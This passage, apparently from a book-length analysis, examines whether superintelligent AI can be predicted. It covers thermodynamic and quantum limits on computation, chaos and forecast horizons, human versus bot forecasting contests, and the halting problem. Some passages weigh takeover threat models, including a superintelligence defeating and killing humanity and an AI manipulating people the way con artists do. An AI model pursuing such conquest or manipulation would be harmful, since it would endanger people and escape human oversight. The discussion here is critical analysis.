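An end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. If you drop 20 grams of ice into 200 grams of water at 80 °C, and no heat escapes, the water will end up at about 65 °C. You can calculate this from the energy needed to melt the ice and warm the meltwater, without following any of the molecules. Yampolskiy describes a similar result by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some of these systems were predictable on a large scale, even though nobody could predict the small-scale details faster than by running them.

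The lottery example passes the question about strategies because, in a fair draw of six numbers from 49, a ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot however you choose it. But this assumes the draw is fair. Eddie Tipton, who worked in security for an association of American lotteries, tampered with the software that generated winning numbers and won several prizes with accomplices.

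According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a melting ice cube to present outcomes such as human extinction as easy to predict. Some critics find this suspicious because forecasts usually become less accurate further into the future. Defenders reply that scientists can make useful predictions about the climate in 2100, although nobody can forecast the weather two months from now. Distant outcomes are sometimes easier to predict, but the balance of energy limits where the climate and melting ice can end up. A forecast of extinction needs a similar limit on the possible outcomes.

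A deeper problem with the comparison is that molecules do not choose where to go. Ice melts in hot water because melted arrangements vastly outnumber frozen ones, and the molecules move among them without any preference. A superintelligence would choose its path, as Deep Blue chooses its moves, and could bring about an outcome that would almost never happen by chance. To predict that outcome, we need to know the system's goals. Critics add that these goals would not be drawn at random from all possible goals, because developers deliberately shape AI systems through training, much as breeders shape dogs. Whether that would make a superintelligence safe depends on how well the training worked.

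The book's prediction combines two claims that need different support. One is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The reasoning about Deep Blue supports this claim, because we can expect a much stronger opponent to win without knowing its moves. The system might also have options that our models leave out, which strengthens the claim by giving it more ways to win.

The other claim is that a superintelligence would have aims that lead it to kill us. This does not hold for every strategy, because an equally capable system that wanted people to flourish would act differently. The extinction forecast therefore depends on an assumption about minds, which needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

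## Predictions that rest on energy, heat and the speed of light

Every computer is a physical object, so a superintelligence that runs on one will use energy, give off heat and wait for signals to arrive. Physicists have calculated the least energy a step of computing can use, the least heat it can give off and the least time it can take. Dividing the joules, kilograms or seconds available to the system by the relevant minimum gives an upper limit on the number of steps it can perform, whatever its goals. Whether that limit matters depends on how it compares with what a task needs and what machines already do.

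### Heat, speed, memory and delay

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. An erased bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or as 1, so two different pasts lead to the same present. The laws that govern particles never merge two states in this way. The difference between the two pasts must therefore survive somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The least energy that one erasure can cost is

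E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. In a warm room, at 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. One joule, about enough to lift a small apple by a metre, pays for 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. The same arithmetic gives the least heat that an ordinary computer must release to try every key to a cipher.

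A second limit comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) to reach a state that measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. If each logical operation requires one such change, a joule allows at most 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a second. Unlike Landauer's limit, which concerns the energy a computer turns into heat, this one concerns the energy it contains.

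The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Jacob Bekenstein derived the bound by considering what would happen if someone lowered such an object into a black hole. If the object held more information than the bound allows, the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of the universe would fall.

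In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) applied limits of this kind to an imagined one-kilogram, one-litre computer that used all the energy in its mass. This "ultimate laptop" could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Lloyd calculated its memory from the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy, and got about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, far below Bekenstein's maximum. The contents would be at nearly 600 million kelvins, and Lloyd compared them to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take slightly more power than the Sun's entire output. Lloyd estimated that a computer with its matter in ordinary form and one bit stored on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second.

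The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a mind can communicate. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the length of Earth's diameter, and a chip running at three billion cycles a second completes about 130 million cycles in that time. A mind spread across the planet could not exchange signals with all its parts before each step. Its parts would have to work independently for long stretches, as the branches of a firm do, or it would have to keep its urgent thinking in one place. The delay matters even in a small machine. Lloyd calculated that each bit in his hypothetical laptop could change about ten billion times while light crossed the machine.

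| Limit | Least cost or greatest amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | kT ln 2 of energy per erased bit | The computer erases bits and passes the heat to surroundings at temperature T |
| Margolus–Levitin | h/4E of time per fully distinguishable change | The system follows quantum mechanics under fixed forces. As a limit on computing, it also assumes one such change per operation |
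| Bekenstein | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | Gravity inside the system is weak, and the second law of thermodynamics extends to black holes |
| Signal delay | Distance divided by c | Nothing carries a message faster than light |

### Two ways round

Intelligence can't change these laws, but a designer can look for a machine that the laws' assumptions don't cover. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, found one in 1973. Most logic gates destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation with gates that lose no information. It saves every intermediate result, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory that held those results to blank. Only the answer is left to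 erase, when someone needs the space. This method takes roughly twice as many steps, and enough memory to hold all the intermediate results.

In principle, then, computing can use as little energy per step as the designer likes. In practice, it still uses energy for two reasons. Random faults occur, and correcting them requires erasing bits. Each step also loses energy to something like friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that in the most realistic models the energy lost in each step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Running such a machine ten times faster would release ten times as much heat per step, or a hundred times as much per second.

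Physicists disagree about whether logically reversible computation will ever be useful. David Wolpert, who proved the theorem about pairs of predicting devices, doubts it. According to *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), notes published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he said that physicists in his field regard it as a non-starter. He may be right about today's engineering. But a prediction about superintelligence that relies on Landauer's principle must still specify that it covers only irreversible computing, because the principle sets no limit on computing that erases nothing.

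The limit on speed also has an exception. Physicists had often read the Margolus–Levitin theorem as setting a maximum clock speed for a given amount of energy, which assumes that each operation takes the computer to a completely different state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer for which that assumption is false. The machine starts in a superposition, a quantum state that combines many stages of the calculation, spread about as widely as the calculation is long. Idle steps at either end ensure that no real work has been done at the start and that nearly all of it has been done at the finish. As the superposition moves forward, it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier, so it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations the machine carries out. The ratio of speed to energy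 therefore grows without limit as the calculation gets longer.

The theorem is still true, but Jordan's design shows that it does not limit computing speed without further premises, so Lloyd's 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> is not a proved maximum for every possible machine. Jordan thought it unlikely that our universe allows unlimited speed, and suggested two possible limits. If quantum bits have a minimum spacing and signals have a maximum speed, neighbouring bits need some minimum time to interact. At a spacing of 0.2 nanometres, about that of atoms in a solid, light takes 7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds to travel between neighbours, which allows each pair about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A cap on the strength of the forces between bits might also be enough. Jordan left open whether the design could work under such a cap, and whether it could withstand noise.

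### How much room is left

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 K, erasing one bit takes at least 2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts could power at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second.

To compare this with real machines, we need to convert arithmetic into erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, estimates that a simple operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. The operation takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose about 2 more. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10<sup>24</sup> such operations. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, the brain would therefore perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Forethought's figure for AI chips is 10<sup>13</sup> operations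 per joule, or 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second on 20 watts.

| On 20 watts at 310 K | Operations per second | Erasures they require | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | About 670,000 times |
| AI chip (2025) | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | About 3.4 million times |
| Landauer's limit | 6.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | None |

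The figure for the brain is the least certain number here, because nobody knows how to count the brain's operations. If it were a hundred times too low, the headroom would still be nearly 7,000-fold. We can therefore predict with some confidence that no conventional chip at this temperature will ever be ten million times as efficient as those of 2025. The limit still allows a chip that is a thousand or a million times as efficient, but we can't use it to predict what a mind could do with either.

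Forethought then estimated how much AI as a whole could improve, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective computing power.

- Better chips could add about two orders of magnitude with present technology, and about six if they came close to Landauer's limit. Reversible chips might go further.
- More chips could add about five if they ran on energy collected on Earth. AI could take a hundred times its current share of the world's electricity, and solar power could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Capturing all of the Sun's light would add another nine.
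- Better software could add about twelve.

In total, effective computing power could grow by 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth, and by 32 with the whole output of the Sun. If it kept growing tenfold a year, the trend Genewein and colleagues estimated, it would take 23 years to reach even the smaller limit.

The six orders of magnitude for chips come mostly from Landauer's principle, along with a guess about erasures per operation, and the Sun's output is measured. The twelve for software come from an estimate of how much training is wasted, not from physics. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would need 10<sup>29</sup> operations of training. That is 100,000 times a human lifetime of learning, which suggested at least five orders of magnitude of waste. Forethought added four to ten more because people spend little of their lives on focused study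 and evolution probably did not find the best possible learning method, then took the middle of the range. More than a third of the 32 orders of magnitude depend on this estimate. It is a reasonable way to guess, but a surprise in computer science could move the answer a long way in either direction.

Counting operations also doesn't measure whether they achieve anything. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) tried to measure learning and control directly, in bits per joule. They measure learning as the amount of new information about the structure of its environment that a system stores per joule used. They base their measure of control on how many different outcomes the system can reliably bring about. A robot that could put a room into any of eight distinguishable arrangements would have three bits of control.

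Learning has a theoretical ceiling of 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule at 300 K, the same as Landauer's figure for erasures, but only for a system that keeps reusing a limited memory. A system supplied with blank memory from outside can provably learn as many bits as that memory will hold while releasing arbitrarily little heat. Blanking the memory still takes energy, but this isn't counted in the system's own energy use. A claim that an AI has beaten the limit should therefore prompt a check of where its memory came from.

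Takahashi and Hayashi, for example, compared two small language models trained on the same text. The larger one used about 4.4 billion more joules and compressed a test text of a billion tokens (words or parts of words) by an extra 450 million bits, a gain of about a tenth of a bit per joule. That is about 21 orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic ceiling. The size of this gap shouldn't be taken literally, since a test text ten times as long would have given ten times the gain. But they conclude that the diminishing returns developers see today come from algorithms and engineering, with no noticeable contribution from thermodynamics.

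The speed of light leaves much less room for improvement. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, so no future cable along the same route could be more than about 1.5 times as fast. Delay is therefore one of the few physical limits that support practical predictions. A superintelligence in London could not get a reply from Sydney, 17,000 kilometres away over the surface, in less than a ninth of a second. Sending the signal through the Earth would cut that minimum by only about a quarter.

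### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a well-known post on the forum LessWrong, uses a physical limit to predict how AI will develop. It argues that the brain is close to the practical limits for a machine of its kind. Cannell reasoned that if brains were a million times less efficient than they could be, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI reached human level, perhaps very quickly. If the brain is already near the limit, matching it will use up most of the available improvement, and progress beyond human level will be slower.

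Cannell was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. The headroom in the table, 670,000, is close to that. Cannell replied that kT ln 2 is the wrong standard for a working computer. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit is about e<sup>−E/kT</sup>, where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit is useless. At one electronvolt, which is about 50 times as much, the chance falls to about one in 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Cannell argued that erasing a bit reliably takes roughly one electronvolt. He added that moving signals along wires uses most of the energy in any such machine, and that a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, acts as a multiplier rather than a simple switch.

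The main rebuttal is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil. It accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but points out that physics does not require the computer to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. A careful design could recover most of it. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, because nothing is erased on the way, so any energy that real wires waste is due to how we build them.

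Cannell answered that conventional computers and brains do lose all of that energy. He said he had meant the limits of conventional computing, and agreed that he should state this qualification more often. Some readers had understood him to be making a stronger claim. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, about a contest to check his analysis, describes the analysis as placing the brain at "a fundamental physical frontier".

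Allowing a factor of 50 for reliability reduces the headroom from 670,000 to about 13,000. To account for the rest, Cannell needs his claims about wires and synapses, which hold only if future designers keep to certain kinds of hardware. So although Landauer's principle is a law of nature, the argument's deciding premise is an engineering estimate about the brain.

Specialists whom Open Philanthropy consulted also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist and one of Bennett's co-authors, thought it very unlikely and gave examples of cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Jared Kaplan, another physicist, compared using the principle to estimate the brain's computing with using the world's population to limit the number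 of fraudulent votes in an American election. The limit is correct but far too loose. Kaplan still found it useful for answering people who say that we know nothing about how much computing the brain does.

Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, the slow rise does not follow. Several readers of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that energy is a small part of the cost of thinking. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt brain for a year would cost $17.50. An AI that used a thousand times as much power would cost $17,500 a year to run, and many employers would pay that for the work of a good engineer. Cannell himself estimated that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. One reader compared brains with birds, which fly a long way on few calories but are slower than airliners, which burn a fuel that birds cannot use.

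Other critics listed ways an AI could improve without making each operation more efficient, such as better algorithms and more chips. Cannell answered some of these. He argued that a thousand processors that together run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network at human speed cannot simply run one copy a thousand times faster, because so much of their work is moving data. He also thought that the brain's software was fairly efficient, though he called this argument "softer and less quantitative". His case is strongest against the scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code during training and becomes vastly more capable within hours on the same hardware. But it depends on how much algorithms can still improve, which thermodynamics does not determine.

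### Waiting for a colder universe

A more ambitious argument uses physics to predict how minds far beyond ours would behave. Landauer's formula implies that erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that advanced civilisations might be waiting for it to cool further. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offered it as an answer to the Fermi paradox.

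The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 K. It will cool as space expands, until in about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K set by the expansion. One joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth could power more computing in that era than the observable universe could now. A patient civilisation would settle a large region, store its resources and remain inactive until then.

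Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis requires much else to be true. Some civilisations must have arisen long before ours, spread widely, learned to coordinate and become able to defend what they hold. They must also care about the far future. On this point, Sandberg and colleagues argue that nearly any goal benefits from more computing, and that a mind able to pause itself would not experience the wait. The hypothesis also predicts that something should be suppressing natural processes that waste resources useful later, which astronomers can check.

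In their rebuttal, Bennett, known for his work on reversible computing, and his colleagues argue that the relevant resource for erasing a bit is order, not energy. Order here means the gap between how disordered a civilisation's resources are and how disordered they could become. Erasing one bit uses one bit of order at any temperature. Erasure uses more resources in a warm universe only if the civilisation has to dump its disorder into the background radiation, and today it has better places to put it.

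Suppose two tanks each hold a kilogram of water, one at 350 K and the other at 290 K. An ideal engine between them can use the flow of heat to erase bits, and put all the resulting entropy into the water. When both tanks reach 320 K, their total entropy has risen by about 37 joules per kelvin, enough for 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> erasures. The temperature of the sky does not affect this number, so waiting for the sky to cool would not allow more erasures.

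The present universe is full of such differences, for example between hot stars and cold dust. Sandberg and colleagues noted that a civilisation could use an ordered store instead of energy to erase information, but thought that making one would take work unless it was found ready-made. Bennett and colleagues reply that ready-made stores are everywhere. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. They add that their model of the cooling universe is crude, and that a more realistic one might remove the reason to wait even then.

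Their argument also suggests that a civilisation could trap some of the background radiation in a container now and use the difference in temperature later, when the rest of space has cooled. It can do more of this if it controls more matter, so the cooling gives it an extra reason to control as much of the universe as possible. The original hypothesis was that the universe looks untouched because civilisations are saving their energy. On the corrected physics, a civilisation with the same goals has a reason to keep expanding and no reason to stop work.

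*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that once we properly allow for scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. There may therefore be no hidden civilisations whose behaviour needs explaining, so our failure to detect any does not rescue the hypothesis.

Even if the original physics had been right, the prediction would still have needed a civilisation that wanted the greatest possible total of computing and did not mind when it happened. A civilisation that cared about people alive now, or preferred a small, beautiful garden to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much thought, would have had no reason to sleep. The prediction therefore depended on an assumption about minds, and the modelling objection applies in full to that assumption.

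If the second law of thermodynamics holds, no civilisation will erase more bits than its supply of order allows. This limit applies to minds we cannot understand as much as to a pocket calculator. But the second law does not determine how much of that supply a civilisation will use, which might be all of it or a trillionth.

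## Predictions that rest on chaos and measurement error

Even a computer that reached every physical limit on heat and speed would have to base its forecasts on measurements, and all measurements contain errors. In many systems a small error stays small. If you misjudge the position of a parked car by a millimetre today, you will still be a millimetre out tomorrow. In a chaotic system the error grows by roughly the same factor in each equal interval of time, until the forecast is no better than a guess.

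In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that this would require perfect measurements, because approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present does not give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. They conclude that some tasks leave little room to outperform people, either because people already do them perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because no intelligence could do them well, as with long-range weather forecasting.

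The prediction horizon is the time it takes for the error to become too large to accept:

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

Here δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ is the growth rate, defined so that the error multiplies by e<sup>λ</sup> in each unit of time. Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast only a little. If the error grows tenfold a day and the forecaster can accept a final error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast is good for three days. Instruments ten times as precise would extend it to four days, but a 30-day forecast would need instruments 10<sup>27</sup> times as precise.

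### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified machine with no slope or friction. The ball bounces among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, with gaps of 5 cm between them.

Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different directions, at least d/2 radians apart (with d in centimetres). Bouncing doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths at least d radians apart. After travelling the 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 5d apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five.

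If the error starts at 10<sup>−10</sup> m, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces multiply it by 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million, and it reaches 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk that the other misses. The growth rate λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, which gives these horizons:

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm (a sheet of paper) | 2.9 |
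| 0.001 mm (a bacterium) | 5.7 |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> m (an atom) | 11.4 |
| 10<sup>−17</sup> m | 21.5 |

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict. The uncertainty principle, which stops anyone from fixing both an object's position and its velocity exactly, restricts heavy objects far less than single particles. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it allows an error of about 10<sup>−17</sup> m. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors already register even smaller movements in 40-kilogram mirrors. The quantum limit is therefore nearer 21 bounces than 12, although the jiggling of warm atoms in the ball and disks would probably ruin the forecast sooner. Heninger's argument still holds, because making the starting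 error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces. We can be confident that no system, however intelligent, will predict the fortieth bounce of a ball that it only watches.

Heninger and Johnson estimate that weather can be forecast about ten days ahead, after which simulations do worse than a guess based on local historical averages. Other estimates are about two weeks. Better instruments may help even less than the formula suggests, because small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. An error in the shape of one thundercloud can double within hours, while an error in the position of a storm system takes days to double.

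Long-run averages often remain predictable in chaotic systems, which is why climate forecasts can reach further ahead than weather forecasts. Heninger and Johnson add that in more complicated systems these averages can also shift unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover details lost to growing errors.

### Avoiding chaos and controlling it

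Heninger also argued that players who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, but his own account of professional pinball suggests otherwise. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the disks. One reviewer of the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted the mathematics but rejected the inference, quoting Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

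Planners can often avoid chaos in the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* considered an AI that only answers questions. If its owners asked it for plans, it would choose ones that don't depend on predicting chaotic events. Similarly, shipping companies cannot forecast the sea a month ahead, so they use ships that survive storms.

A planner that can't avoid chaos may be able to control it. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting, expected people to predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable parts. He reasoned that a system sensitive to small errors is also sensitive to small pushes. Suppose a device can measure a pinball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge the ball after each bounce. By the next disk the error has grown to about half a millimetre, and the device measures again and corrects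 it. The error never gets near a centimetre, so the device can keep the ball among the disks for as long as it keeps working, and it only needs to forecast one bounce ahead.

One commenter on the pinball article gave real examples of unstable systems being controlled. In experimental fusion reactors, fast control systems hold chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Kapitza's pendulum balances upside down without sensors or forecasts because a motor shakes its pivot very quickly. The same commenter listed ways to get a high score that don't depend on how the ball bounces, such as opening the back of the machine and reprogramming it. Calculations about disks can't exclude these methods because they are outside the model.

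As another commenter pointed out, controlling a chaotic system works only while the controller keeps intervening, because the system soon drifts off course after the last intervention. The interventions must also be fast or strong enough, and nobody can steer a hurricane some seventy years after von Neumann's death. Opponents can counteract the interventions, or make themselves harder to predict by basing their decisions on random numbers.

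Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might protect people from manipulation. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and if this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. They leave open how much chaos in neurons affects the brain as a whole. But con artists manipulate people without knowing what they will say next, by adjusting the story after each answer, much as the device corrects the ball. Chaos would therefore protect someone who leaves the conversation more than someone who stays.

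The general argument from chaos to weak planning also implies that people cannot plan effectively, yet they farm, sail and sell insurance under unpredictable weather. The prediction that a superintelligence could not outplan us depends on the further premise that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which chaos theory does not establish.

### Have people already reached the ceiling?

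Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, proposed something close to that premise for world events in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, and teams of them in particular, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance do happen.)

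The horizon formula doesn't support this prediction, because nobody has equations for an election or knows how fast errors in forecasting one grow. The prediction is more like a hardness conjecture, since its main support is that able people have tried to do better and failed.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI programs that research a question and give a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score per question for each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

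| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time. But the contest was too noisy to show that the teams are equal, and Wilson's figures are compatible with a true gap of about six points in either direction. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

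Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter as individuals. In spring 2026 people came first and second and a bot came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot was leading by 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now works with a company that makes forecasting bots. AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top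 ten partway through the summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie between AI models and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own test. The human forecasts in that test date from 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects that the test compares improving machines with a fixed human score. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Wilson's contest, in which people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

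Human experts seem to have forecast company earnings much less accurately than is possible. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that the AI beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about once in 84,000 attempts. However, analysts' estimates tend to be too low, so some of the AI's advantage may come from correcting a known bias. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also about geopolitics, not earnings.

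### A ceiling or a passing stage

A tie between people and bots in 2026 could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that the bots are still improving and happen to be passing the human level. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will keep improving until it is far better than the best people at about 70 per cent.

Daniel Reeves, whose case for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy Alexander discusses, co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and film takings. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for example by capping spending on players. He compares forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the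 outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Markets improved on that by 0.04 for sport, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 for mostly geopolitical questions. World events are evidently easier to predict than sport, though this doesn't show where the limit lies.

Alexander guessed at the limit by analogy, using a scale on which professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. In one analogy, people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess grandmasters are from perfect play. His three analogies put the maximum at 56, 65 and 85. The practical gain would be modest. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that was going to happen, a forecaster with these scores would give it 54 to 62 per cent on average. None of these figures is a bound, and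 different analogies would give different ones.

More seasons would help settle whether there is a ceiling, if people keep taking part. With a ceiling, the gap between bots and people would stay near zero. If the trend continued at Alexander's estimate of 0.9 points a month, bots would gain about 11 points on his scale in a year. He expects a good idea of the answer by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028. Contests may need more questions for this, because halving the noise takes four times as many.

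Researchers could also average the forecasts of people and bots. Averaging would not improve a forecast that already used everything knowable, so if the average reliably beat both teams, neither had reached the limit of predictability. Repeated errors in one direction are another sign of room to improve, since chance alone would produce errors in both directions. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

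Researchers could measure irreducible forecasting error most clearly in a world they can replay. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because anyone can reload a saved position and play on from it many times. Suppose one side wins 700 of 1,000 replays. The best possible forecast from that position is then about 70 per cent, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22, of which 0.21 is irreducible and 0.01 is the forecaster's own error. The method can show how close forecasters come to the best possible score in a game, but it can't show what that score is in politics, because nobody can replay an election.

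Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, a system that forecasts no better than people could still plan better. Two rivals could be equally unsure who will win an election, for example, while only one has a detailed plan for either result. Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and answered 7 per cent. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. For $8,000, a planner could buy a thousand of the AI forecasts, enough to check every step of a plan and prepare for each way it might fail.

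## Predictions that rest on what computers cannot do, or cannot do quickly

A planner with perfect measurements would still have to work out what follows from them. Mathematicians have proved that no computer can do certain calculations, and many other calculations seem to take far too long. People cite these limits to argue both that nobody can make a superintelligence safe and that a superintelligence would be too weak to change much.

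### A question that no program can always answer

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Some cases are easy. A program that prints "hello" once will stop, and a program that counts upwards without end will not. Others are extremely hard. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers with a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> and n greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. To show that this program runs for ever, mathematicians had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years.

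Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. The usual version of his argument relies on a contrarian program, much like the one behind the time hierarchy theorem. Suppose a checker always gives the correct answer. The contrarian takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program will stop when given its own text. It then runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the contrarian is given its own text, the checker's answer must be wrong, so no such checker can exist. The argument holds however much time and memory the checker has, so faster computers don't help.

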